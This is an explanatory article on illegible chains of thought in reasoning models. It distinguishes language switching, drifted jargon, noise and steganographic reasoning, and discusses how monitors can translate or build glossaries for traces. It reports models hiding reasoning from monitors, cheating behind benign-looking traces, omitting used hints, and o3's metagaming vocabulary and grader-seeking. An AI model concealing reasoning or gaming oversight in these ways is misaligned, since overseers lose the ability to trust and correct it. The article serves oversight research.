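# Telling language switching, jargon, noise and steganography apart in reasoning traces

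## What four things get called illegible reasoning?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write a trace before answering. Developers and safety researchers check these traces for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task or mislead a user. The reader of a trace is called a monitor, and may be a person or, since models write far more text than people can check, another program.

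A monitor can only use a trace that it can follow. Legibility means how easily a given reader can follow a trace, but the word "illegible" has come to cover several different faults. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study of 14 models, describes illegible traces as a mix of nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters. These may have nothing in common except that they confuse the reader. In language switching, a Chinese clause in an English trace keeps its ordinary meaning. In jargon, a familiar English word may have taken on a new sense during training. Noise, such as a run of random words, may mean nothing at all. Writers on AI safety often also discuss steganography, the possibility that a model hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, although such a trace would be easy to read.

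### Why models write traces

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), and it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares this limit with multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 in one's head. Most people get as far as the first partial product, 17,468, and forget it while working on the next. Writing the number on paper prevents this. A model's output serves the same purpose as the paper, because once 17,468 is in the text, the model can use it to compute the next step.

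So the trace exists because it helps the model answer, and its use to a monitor is a by-product. How useful it is depends on whether the model needed the text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) builds on a distinction from Emmons and colleagues between problems hard enough that the written steps are part of the computation and easier ones, where the model may settle the answer first and write the steps as a rationalisation. Text is load-bearing when the model needs its content to reach the answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses this term in its tests.

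A monitor can work from an incomplete record of the computation, as long as any dangerous part shows up in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats faithfulness (whether a trace reflects what drives the model) and monitorability (whether a monitor will catch errors or cheating) as separate properties, so evidence for one does not establish the other.

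### What the training rewards

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct final result and does not score the reasoning that led to it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one version. The researchers first trained a model called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. They left the reasoning itself unconstrained because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover.

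For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training procedure compared the reward r of each attempt with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, the other 12 score 0, and all 16 use the tags properly, so the format reward cancels out. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58.

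The calculation uses nothing else about the text. A correct attempt gets +1.73 whether it is in tidy English, switches to Chinese halfway, or repeats a word to no purpose. Training then raises the probability of the whole attempt, including any stray words. With this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

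The full training formula also penalises the model, separately from the reward, for moving away from a reference model. The original reference had learned its style from ordinary text. But DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer compared the model with the original.

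*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* points out that changes that break comprehension tend not to survive in human languages, because listeners have to understand speakers. A reasoning trace can lead to the right answer whether or not anyone understands it, so its wording can change in ways that readers can't follow, but it doesn't have to. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, an essay on traces from DeepSeek V3.2 and other openly available models, finds mostly the clipped shorthand that people write when they work fast. This is some evidence that the text a model first learned from still influences its style, though the evidence from V3.2 is weaker because DeepSeek also rewarded it for sticking to one language.

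Developers can reward readable traces directly, but doing so may remove the information that makes a trace worth reading. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an argument from Korbak and colleagues and from Shah and Dragan that traces are worth reading because training shaped them to be useful for the answer, not to look a particular way. The paper also notes that when Baker and colleagues penalised bad reasoning in traces, the model cheated while producing benign-looking traces.

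### Three questions that separate the kinds

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish a legibility score, from 0 to 4, for whether a person with the user's language abilities can follow the reasoning without outside help. A falling score would show that traces are getting harder to read, but not why. For an English-speaking user, a grader should mark down both a clear Chinese paragraph and a paragraph of gibberish, while a trace containing hidden reasoning could get full marks. Telling these cases apart requires asking more than whether the user can follow the text.

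Noise tokens are tokens whose content has no bearing on the answer, whatever caused them. Liu and colleagues measure whether the content matters separately from whether deleting the text does harm, because a model might use the positions of meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, for extra computation. Tokens used this way are called filler tokens, and they are as meaningless to a reader as any other noise.

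Language switching and drifted jargon differ in whether outsiders already have what they need to understand the text. In language switching, a model moves between human languages within one trace, but each word keeps its usual meaning, so anyone who speaks the languages can read it, and a translation program can translate it. In drifted jargon, a model uses words in senses that ordinary readers don't share and no dictionary lists. Readers have to work out the meanings from how the model uses the words, as they have tried to do with traces from OpenAI's o3 model.

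Steganographic reasoning is the kind whose text looks like something it is not. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) defines it as using a scratchpad to reason about one topic while the text appears to reason about another.

| Kind | Does the answer depend on the content? | Does an outsider have the key? | Does it look like something it is not? |
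|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | Yes, where the switched words carry a step | Yes | No |
| Drifted jargon | Yes, where the words carry a step | No | No |
| Noise tokens | No | There is no key | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | No | Yes |

The rows describe stretches of text, and a single trace can contain several of them. Drifted jargon is the hardest case for the last column because readers may take a familiar word in its usual sense, but the passage is still openly about the problem at hand. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, makes the same distinction as that column. It groups language mixing, jargon and compressed sentences as "linguistic drift", treats steganography separately, and recommends that people stop calling drift steganography. The question about the key divides drift further, which matters in practice because a translator can handle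 Chinese but not a private vocabulary.

### One sum, several traces

Take a made-up question. A shop has 17 boxes of 6 eggs, and 5 eggs break. How many are left? A plain trace would be "17 × 6 = 102. 102 − 5 = 97." With a switch into Spanish it might become:

> 17 × 6 = 102, ahora restamos 5 y quedan 97.

The Spanish means "now we subtract 5 and 97 are left". A reader without Spanish needs a translator, and after that nothing is missing. Drifted jargon is less obliging:

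> Stack 17 by 6, lantern 102. Prune 5, lantern 97.

"Lantern" means the result so far, and "prune" means subtraction. Translation software can't help, because the words are already English. A patient reader can still work out the meanings from the numbers, and could confirm them with a few dozen more traces in which "lantern" comes before every running total. A trace about whether to deceive a user would have no arithmetic to check a guess against.

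Among noise tokens the same sum might look like this:

> 17 × 6 = 102 velvet velvet onward velvet 102 − 5 velvet = 97.

Without "velvet" and "onward", the plain sum remains. A reader who looks for a meaning in "velvet" is wasting time, and may well find one that isn't there. Noise and jargon can look alike on the page, so it takes a test on the model, not a closer reading, to show that the model uses "lantern" but not "velvet".

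To see what steganographic reasoning looks like, suppose the model has also been asked for packing advice. Its trace is a short, sensible note on what to take for a weekend away. The note doesn't mention eggs or arithmetic, but the model has used it to work out 97. A monitor that scores readability would pass this trace because it reads well, whereas language switches, jargon and noise all give a reader some sign of trouble.

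A correct answer after such a note would not prove that the model had hidden anything in it, because models can do a sum this small without writing it down. Hidden reasoning is more likely when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without written steps.

The table excludes two related faults, unfaithfulness and mere terseness. An unfaithful trace may read well, but it omits or misstates what led the model to its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a planted hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one. A merely terse trace, such as "17×6 102, less 5, 97", drops words but uses the remaining ones in their usual sense.

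### Encoded reasoning and steganography

Encoded reasoning is reasoning in a private notation that is visibly strange and not concealed. An example would be the model working out the egg sum in symbols of its own, with no packing note around them. Encoded reasoning gets the same answers in the table as drifted jargon, but differs from it in extent. Jargon shifts some of the words, and the rest of the sentence helps the reader guess what they mean, while a wholly private notation leaves the reader much less to start from. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) describes how jargon could grow into a private notation, as a few idiosyncratic words are joined by more until they form a new language. It offers this as one of six possible explanations for strange traces.

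Encoded reasoning is easier for a monitor to notice than disguised reasoning. A program can flag unreadable notation without understanding it, but well-disguised reasoning gives no sign that anything is hidden.

Papers use these names inconsistently. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) uses "steganographic reasoning" for a model that passes information to its own later steps through encoded text. Schulz and colleagues classify that setting as encoded reasoning, because the model did not disguise its work as text about something else. Liu and colleagues use "encoded reasoning" for both visible codes and information hidden in readable prose, and Schulz, in the 2025 roadmap, also applies the term to linguistic drift. A claim that a model has learned "encoded" or "steganographic" reasoning can therefore refer to anything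 from odd vocabulary to a real disguise, so it helps to check what the text looked like.

Steganography also covers two abilities, one much harder than the other. In steganographic messaging, a model hides a value it already has, such as the number 102 in the packing note. In steganographic reasoning, the model must hide 102, recover it from its own note and subtract 5, while keeping the note sensible. *NEST* (2026) likewise requires the model to encode and decode within a single piece of writing, and the computation to depend on the hidden text, so that rewording the note might break the computation. Messaging alone can get a secret past a monitor, but working through a hard problem out of sight would take steganographic reasoning, which nobody had yet observed in a production model when Schulz and colleagues wrote.

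## Is translation enough when a model switches language?

Translation is usually enough. A monitor that can't read a Chinese passage can run it through a translator without studying the model that wrote it. Developers have mostly tried to stop the switching instead, and the research on why models switch is relevant to whether developers should prevent it.

### DeepSeek's remedy

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it worked examples of good reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the resulting mixture of English and Chinese to the base model, which had learned from text in many languages, especially those two. The mixing happened again in later training runs, particularly when the training questions were in several languages.

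For R1, the more readable successor, DeepSeek started with thousands of example traces in a conversational style. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A 200-word trace with 20 words in the wrong language scores 0.9. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer is worth 1, that trace gets 1.9 when its answer is correct. A trace wholly in the target language gets 2 with a correct answer and 1 with a wrong one. So correctness still counts for far more than language when some attempts at a question are correct and others are wrong.

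On an easy question, a small difference in language score can affect training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, because each score's distance from the mean is divided by the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts are correct, and the 8 that stay in one language score 2 while the 8 that mix languages score 1.9. The mean is 1.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the consistent attempts get an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones get −1. Correct and wrong attempts get the same advantages when half the attempts are right and language doesn't affect the score.

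DeepSeek tested the effects of this reward on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small distilled model (one trained on a larger model's output), not on R1 itself. Without the reward, the model's traces became less consistent in language as training went on. With it, consistency held steady, accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same, and accuracy in coding fell slightly. DeepSeek used the reward despite this drop because people prefer traces they can read.

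The formula depends only on which language each word belongs to. An English word therefore gets full credit even if the model uses it with a private meaning or, as R1 still sometimes does, at random.

### How much do models mix?

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found that the reward didn't end the mixing in R1 either. It tested twelve models: R1, six models distilled from it, four models from the Chinese Qwen family, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. One set of questions was logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles came in six languages and got harder as the number of characters rose from two to eight. The other set covered 18 subjects from a multiple-choice exam in 15 languages.

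A program identified the language of each line in a trace. Wang and colleagues then averaged the shares of each language over all the traces in a set and computed the entropy, which is zero when everything is in one language and rises as the mixture becomes more even:

entropy = −Σ p × log p, where p is the share of each language

For a trace that is 90% English and 10% Chinese, with logarithms to base 2, the English part contributes 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 and the Chinese part contributes 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332. The total is about 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split between two languages.

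R1 scored 0.48 on the puzzles in French and 0.22 in Hindi, but only 0.02 in English and 0.08 in Chinese. Wang and colleagues don't give the base of their logarithm, so the French figure is hard to convert into a share of text. If only two languages were involved, the minority language took up about a tenth of the lines if the logarithm is base 2, or nearly a fifth if it is natural.

The measure also misses differences that matter to a monitor. Because the averaging comes first, nine English traces and one Chinese trace score the same as ten traces that are each a tenth Chinese. A model that answers every Arabic question with a wholly English trace scores zero. Entropy also doesn't reflect how often the language changes, so Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, use a second measure, the fraction of pairs of neighbouring tokens that differ in language. In a trace of 100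 tokens, ten Chinese tokens in one block in the middle give 2 changes out of a possible 99, or 0.02. Ten Chinese tokens scattered singly give 20 changes, or 0.20, and leave a translator with isolated words instead of a whole passage.

Despite these gaps, the results of Wang and colleagues show a clear pattern. Models mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. They also mixed more on harder questions. For the 70-billion-parameter distilled model, entropy rose from 0.11 in elementary mathematics to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. Science and mathematics brought more mixing than the humanities, although the models' accuracy did not indicate that those subjects were harder for them. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question, so a user who reads only the answer may not notice that the trace changed language.

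### Does switching help the model?

If switching languages helps the model, banning it lowers accuracy, and developers have a reason to allow it and translate the reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested this by blocking every token outside a permitted script (writing system) during the reasoning, then letting the model write its answer freely. The table shows accuracy on the puzzles, averaged over three distilled R1 models. Han means Chinese characters.

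| Language of the question | No constraint | Own script only | Latin only | Han only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

The effect was largest for Hindi questions. The models solved almost none of the puzzles when confined to Hindi's own script, but did much better when confined to the Latin alphabet than when their script was unrestricted. Keeping to the language's own script barely reduced performance on English, French and Chinese questions.

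These figures are better evidence about which language a model should reason in than about whether it should mix languages, because a model limited to Latin script on a Hindi question may reason entirely in English. Wang and colleagues conclude that letting the model use the question's script alongside Latin or Han gives worse results, but their Arabic figures include a large exception. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 81% of the puzzles when it could use both Arabic and Han script, compared with 49% when it could use only Latin.

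In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a Qwen model. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model switched languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese prompts and 0.6% of its responses to English ones. When Li and colleagues blocked English words in the responses to Chinese prompts, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

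The same restriction raised accuracy on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues suggest that the model was better at these problems in Chinese but kept switching into English out of habit. To label individual switches as helpful, harmful or neutral, they generated the rest of the response with and without each switch. In one labelled set, which included some forced switches, 2,020 of 2,670 switches did not affect whether the answer was right, 382 helped and 268 did harm. A small classifier that used the model's internal activations to block harmful switches and insert helpful ones raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the examination problems, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

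Even when switching languages makes no difference to how well the model does, the model may still need the passage that follows the switch. The test shows that the model would have done as well writing that passage in the other language, but it doesn't show that the model could have skipped the step.

The drop on MATH500 may also overstate what the model gains from English. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking a word just as the model is about to write it could by itself lower accuracy. DeepSeek's 7B model, which learned during training to keep to one language, showed no noticeable loss in mathematics. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a model that has time to adapt may not need the second language much. Both Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues cite the drop in performance from DeepSeek's reward as a sign that mixing is useful, but a slight loss in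 coding on one small model is weak evidence for that.

In a 2026 follow-up covering more languages, Lin and Jurgens collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages and estimated which features of switching are associated with correct answers, controlling for model strength, question difficulty and how well resourced the language is. Traces were more often correct when the switches were semantically accurate, meaning that the foreign word was the right word, and less often correct when the switches were fluent. Frequent switching had no significant association with correctness in these traces, but it was associated with wrong answers across the full set of more than 80,000 traces they analysed, many of them from models they had fine-tuned. These are correlations, and a model that is already struggling with a question may switch more.

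Deliberate mixing can work too. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), researchers generated training traces that kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean and the rest of the reasoning in English. In most cases, models trained on these traces beat models trained on all-Korean or all-English ones. This designed mixture is tidier than what reinforcement learning produces, but it shows that mixing languages needn't harm the reasoning.

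### Three explanations

DeepSeek attributes the switching to training data, which accounts well for which languages appear. English and Chinese dominate both the training text and the mixed-language traces. Lin and Jurgens found that questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often produced traces mainly in Chinese, although the three languages have little in common with Chinese or with one another. Questions in most other languages produced traces mainly in English.

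Training data can't explain why the amount of switching changes in later stages of training. In the model family Li and colleagues studied, the base model switched on 14.8% of Chinese problems. That fell to 8.8% after training on human-written answers and human preferences, but was 77.4% in QwQ-32B-Preview, after outcome-based reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's models fit this pattern less well. R1-Zero switched on 10.9% of Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, the reverse of what DeepSeek's account would suggest. Li and colleagues think this may be because they had each model always write its most probable next token, which would hide switches that appear only when a model samples less likely ones.

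A second explanation is that the model uses English or Chinese as a pivot, a language it works better in than the language of the question. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows the token a model would favour if it stopped at an intermediate layer. For Hindi questions, the middle layers favoured Latin-script tokens, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common in both the layers and the written traces. If this explanation is right, switching lets the model write a step in the language it was already using. The habits that Li and colleagues describe in QwQ-32B-Preview partly fit this explanation. Most often, the model puts a short English phrase into a Chinese sentence. For example, it describes division by zero as "undefined", a word that takes one token while the Chinese equivalents take two. It also uses English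 for technical terms like "Cauchy".

But the same model tends to switch languages entirely when it gets stuck, and it often still fails. This looks more like a side effect of the reward than a pivot to a new approach, since outcome-based training also reinforces switches that only coincided with a right answer.

Li and colleagues saw language switching spread during the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the start, 25% of its responses to English problems contained a switch, and those scored 0.438 on average, against 0.281 for the rest. After 1,800 steps, every response contained one. This is equally consistent with switches that improved the answers and switches that only happened to occur in better ones. The evidence is also weak. Switched responses scored lower at step 1,200 (0.555 against 0.611), although Li and colleagues say they consistently did better. The percentages are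 all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a small sample, and the larger distilled models in the same study never switched on English problems.

The explanations are compatible, and the most plausible account combines them all. The model learns the languages from its training data, a reward that ignores language lets them into the trace, and some of the switches then help the model reason. A monitor therefore can't dismiss a switched passage as a harmless quirk, since it may contain the step that decides the answer.

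### Why translation works

Wang and colleagues illustrate language mixing with a question about how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model works out in English that such numbers must be multiples of 60, switches to Chinese to list them and note that 60 × 2 = 120 is over 100, then returns to English for the conclusion. A reader who doesn't know Chinese misses the step that rules out a second number, but any competent translator can restore it.

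The translator can do this because the Chinese words have publicly known meanings. Millions of people established those meanings before the model existed, and the model learned them from those people's writing. The translator doesn't need access to the model or its other traces. Two translators can work independently and compare their results, and a bilingual person can settle a disagreement.

Translation may still lose some precision. Li and colleagues point out that one Chinese expression for "undefined" also means "meaningless", as in a sentence about someone's wasted effort. A careless translator could therefore write "meaningless" instead of "undefined" in a step about dividing by zero. A reader would catch the mistake from the surrounding mathematics or by checking a dictionary.

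Before translating, a monitor has to find the foreign text. Li and colleagues could separate Chinese from English by character, once they had removed formulas and the letters that name variables and triangles. This doesn't work for Spanish and English, which share most of their letters. The line-by-line method of Wang and colleagues can separate those two, but it labels many mixed-language lines "unknown". The simplest solution is to translate the whole trace and keep the original beside it.

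Switching can make a trace easier to monitor. If a model answers a Hindi question in English, an overseer who reads English needs no translator for the reasoning. But *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a legibility score of 0 to any trace that leaves the language of the prompt, because an unexpected switch is an anomaly that a monitor should flag. The paper acknowledges that this rule may not work when a model has a dominant reasoning language. It is reasonable to flag a switch so that the trace gets translated, but the flag doesn't measure how much of the reasoning a reader can recover.

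### Where translation fails

Automated monitors are language models, and they are weaker in some languages than in others. The evidence is indirect, because the studies above tested models that solve problems, not monitors that look for misbehaviour. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports that models did about 11% worse on average when questions mixed two languages, across 16 language pairs. Mixing also led the models to make unsupported claims and illogical leaps in their reasoning. A monitor that reads a mixed trace could make similar mistakes. Denser mixing did less damage than occasional mixing, so the number of foreign words is a poor guide to the risk.

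Models mostly switch into English and Chinese, which monitors and translators are likely to handle best. They are more likely to struggle with a trace that stays in a less common language because the user wrote in it. Burmese gives some idea of the risk. Lin and Jurgens had a language model rate the switching in traces that answered Burmese questions. It rated the text as highly fluent but less accurate, meaning that the sentences read naturally but some of the words were wrong. The rater was also imperfect, since its fluency scores on a separate set of mixed-language text correlated only moderately with the reference scores, at 0.45.

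A foreign word in a private sense causes a different kind of failure. Take the egg problem again, and suppose the trace is in Spanish:

> 17 por 6, farol 102. Podar 5, farol 97.

A correct translation is "17 by 6, lantern 102. Prune 5, lantern 97." This is the drifted jargon from the earlier example, where "lantern" meant the result so far, and the monitor still doesn't know that after reading the translation. A translation could also mislead the monitor, because "farol" also means a bluff in card games. A translator that picked that sense would write "bluff 102", which might lead an overseer to look for deception in an arithmetic problem about eggs.

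A fluent English translation makes a strange word in the original harder to spot. If the translator replaces it with whatever fits the sentence, readers can't tell from the translation whether the guess was right.

The same smoothing can make noise look meaningful. Suppose a trace contains the Chinese words for "apple", "therefore", "bridge", "already" and "temperature", with no grammar to connect them. A translation system learns to produce good sentences, so it may well return something like "The apple bridge has therefore already reached temperature." A monitor that sees only the English would have to interpret a claim, although the original made none.

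A word-for-word gloss next to the fluent translation would guard against both problems. In the gloss, the five Chinese words remain a list, and "farol" is always "lantern", so a reader can notice that it keeps appearing before a number. Comparing two translation systems also helps, because their translations are more likely to differ for nonsense than for an ordinary sentence. Matching translations are weaker evidence, because systems trained on similar text can repair nonsense in the same way.

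## How can a monitor read words that have changed their meaning?

A monitor needs a glossary to read jargon whose meaning has drifted. To make one, someone has to collect the uses of each strange word, guess what it means and test the guess. The glossary then applies to only one version of one model. The best-documented case of this drift is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

### What happened to o3's vocabulary

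In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied metagaming, their word for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of a task. In one scenario, the model faces an impossible coding task and reasons about what hidden tests will run after it submits its answer. They examined versions of o3 that OpenAI saved during the part of its reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capabilities, before any safety training. Metagaming became more common during this training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks.

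The model's words for oversight changed too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across five alignment tests. The model rarely used these terms early in training. Later it used them more, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. In a story about a factory, "the watchers" would ordinarily be people who watch the factory, but as training went on, the word became more likely to mean whoever might be checking the model's work.

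"Redwood" seems to have taken on an even broader meaning. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, sometimes recognised that it was being tested but named the wrong tester, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think this may not be a mistake about the tester, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Across the five tests, the word appeared even more often than "OpenAI". A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* reads Schoen and Nitishinskaya's chart as showing up to 0.35 uses per 1,000 tokens, or three to four in a trace of 10,000 tokens.

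A monitor that takes "Redwood" literally would record that the model has a false belief about who is running the test. If the monitor knows the word's wider sense, it would record that the model believes this is a test, which may well be true. The second reading matters more to an overseer because models sometimes behave differently when they think someone is testing them.

Some of the shift in "watchers" and "scoreboard" may reflect a change in what the model was writing about, not in what the words mean. The model wrote more about oversight as training went on, so any word that can refer to an overseer would have referred to one more often. An English speaker could also invent "scoreboard" on the spot as a metaphor for a grader. A stronger sign of drift would be the model calling a grader "the watchers" even in a story that has its own watchers. Whether or not the words' meanings have drifted,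 a monitor still has to know which watchers the model means.

### Counting rare words

To look for unusual words, Schoen and Nitishinskaya used a method from Appendix G of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. The method, which OpenAI's copy of the metagaming post describes in a footnote, compares how often a word occurs in traces with how often it occurs in ordinary web text:

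ratio = word's share of the traces / word's share of web text

A word that appears once per 10,000 words in the traces and once per 10 million words in web text has a ratio of 1,000. Researchers then look at the words with the most extreme ratios. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the traces as in web text, according to a figure from the paper given in the comments on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*. Schoen adds there that the odd words were more common in answers to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, than in tests of alignment. So the model wrote them even without a scenario about oversight.

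The ratio's maximum depends on how common the word is in web text. A word can't make up more than 100% of a trace, so one that makes up 1 in 10,000 words of web text can't have a ratio above 10,000. Only a word that appears fewer than about 17 times per million words of web text can reach 60,000.

Familiar words with new senses therefore rank low on the list. Suppose, for illustration, that "scoreboard" accounts for 2 in every million words on the web and 40 in every million in the traces. Its ratio would be 20, but hundreds of ordinary programming words would score as high because the model writes a lot about code. If a model uses a word as often as before but means something new by it half the time, the ratio doesn't change.

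This matches what happened with o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", whereas words like "disclaim" and "illusions" were easy to see. The easy words are less useful because they turn up mostly in degenerate passages where o3 repeats itself, while a sentence about what the scoreboard will show looks normal and may describe a plan.

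A better search would compare the contexts of a word, not its frequency. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, did this for one word, "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. A program converts each use, with its surroundings, into a list of numbers and groups similar uses into clusters. The researchers then compare the mix of clusters at two checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training). Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

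divergence = entropy of the average mix − average entropy of the two mixes

Suppose that early in training 90% of the uses of "watchers" refer to people in the story and 10% to graders, and that later the split is 30% to 70%. The average of the two splits is 60% to 40%, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The separate splits have entropies of 0.469 and 0.881 bits, which average 0.675. The divergence is the difference, about 0.30 bits. If the model had instead used "watchers" ten times as often with the same 90–10 split, the divergence would be zero. The divergence therefore detects a change in the word's meaning, which the frequency ratio misses.

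The use of "wait" clearly changed during one reinforcement learning run. Kou and colleagues found a divergence of 0.05 between the start and end of the run, compared with 0.002 between two random halves of the starting model's own uses. Nobody seems to have run the measure on every frequent word in a frontier model's traces, but doing so would give human readers a shorter list of words to check. They would still have to read the passages, because a word's context can change without its meaning changing.

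### Building a glossary

Once a word looks suspicious, the interpreter collects every use of it, including the ones that seem ordinary. Take a made-up line from a trace about fixing a program:

> Scoreboard probably reads only the last line, so get the last line right.

"Scoreboard" might mean a program that grades the work, a display inside the software, or the model's own tally of finished steps. A monitor can't tell which meaning is intended from a single line, but it probably can after reading two hundred.

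The collection has to include variant forms. In the run that Kou and colleagues followed, the total rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens, while the share of uses written as "Wait" with a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. Searching only for the comma form would have shown a rise from about 4.4 to 4.7 uses per 1,000 tokens and missed most of the increase.

Next, the interpreter sorts the uses by checkpoint. If early uses of "scoreboard" refer to displays and later ones don't, the early uses show where the new sense came from and roughly when it arrived. A language model can do this sorting very badly. Kou and colleagues had two models judge whether sentences from the first and last checkpoints really revised an earlier step, and compared their labels with those of human experts. The revision rate rose from 1.3% to 15.9% by the experts' labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% by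 one model's labels. The audit covered only 60 sentences, but it gives a reason to check a sample by hand at each checkpoint instead of once for the whole collection.

The proposed meaning should be specific enough to be proved wrong. "Something to do with evaluation" fits almost any use of "scoreboard", while "the program that assigns the score" fits only some. The interpreter can also ask the model about the word. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) tries this with new words that researchers deliberately trained into a model, for example by asking for synonyms, and warns that the answers may be unrelated or invented. However, in the comments on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reports that models seem confused by o3's vocabulary when a user writes it in a prompt. Schoen doesn't accept this as evidence that the words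 are empty, because a model may handle a word differently in a prompt than in a reasoning trace.

The same 2025 paper suggests how to test a proposed meaning. Its plug-in evaluation replaces the new word in a prompt with the meaning that the model gave and measures whether the replacement has the same effect on the model's behaviour. An interpreter of traces can adapt this by stopping a trace just after the strange word, replacing the word with its proposed meaning and letting the model continue. Because models vary from run to run, each version needs many continuations. Imagine these results:

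| Word in the trace | Runs in which the model goes on to look for grading code |
|---|---|
| "scoreboard" (original) | 60 of 100 |
| "grader" | 57 of 100 |
| "display" | 22 of 100 |
| word deleted | 25 of 100 |

Here "grader" preserves the behaviour and "display" doesn't, which supports the first meaning. The last two rows are essential. If deleting the word had also preserved the behaviour in 58 of 100 runs, the match between "scoreboard" and "grader" wouldn't be evidence for that meaning, because the word wouldn't be affecting the next step. A failed substitution is harder to interpret, because the model may depend on the exact word even when the proposed meaning is right.

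Finally, the meaning has to predict what the model does in traces that the interpreter hasn't used yet. Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed that as o3 reasoned more about reward, it also searched its environment more for a grader that it assumed was there, which could serve as such a check. If "scoreboard" means a grader, a reader who sees the word should be able to say that such a search is more likely before seeing the next action.

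The interpreter can also change the scenario and check whether the model's use of the word changes. In one of the five tests, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model in one version that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in a second version that scoring below it would. During training, reasoning about being in an evaluation rose significantly only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. A similar pair of scenarios, one with a grader and one without, would show whether the model's use of "scoreboard" depends on the presence of a grader.

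Few people can do all this. The traces of o3 are hidden from the public, and according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), Apollo Research had access to them only during the project and could request only a limited amount. Comparing checkpoints also requires access to them, and developers of closed models normally don't share them. An outside monitor with only the finished model can collect uses of a word and test substitutions, but it can't see how the word's meaning developed.

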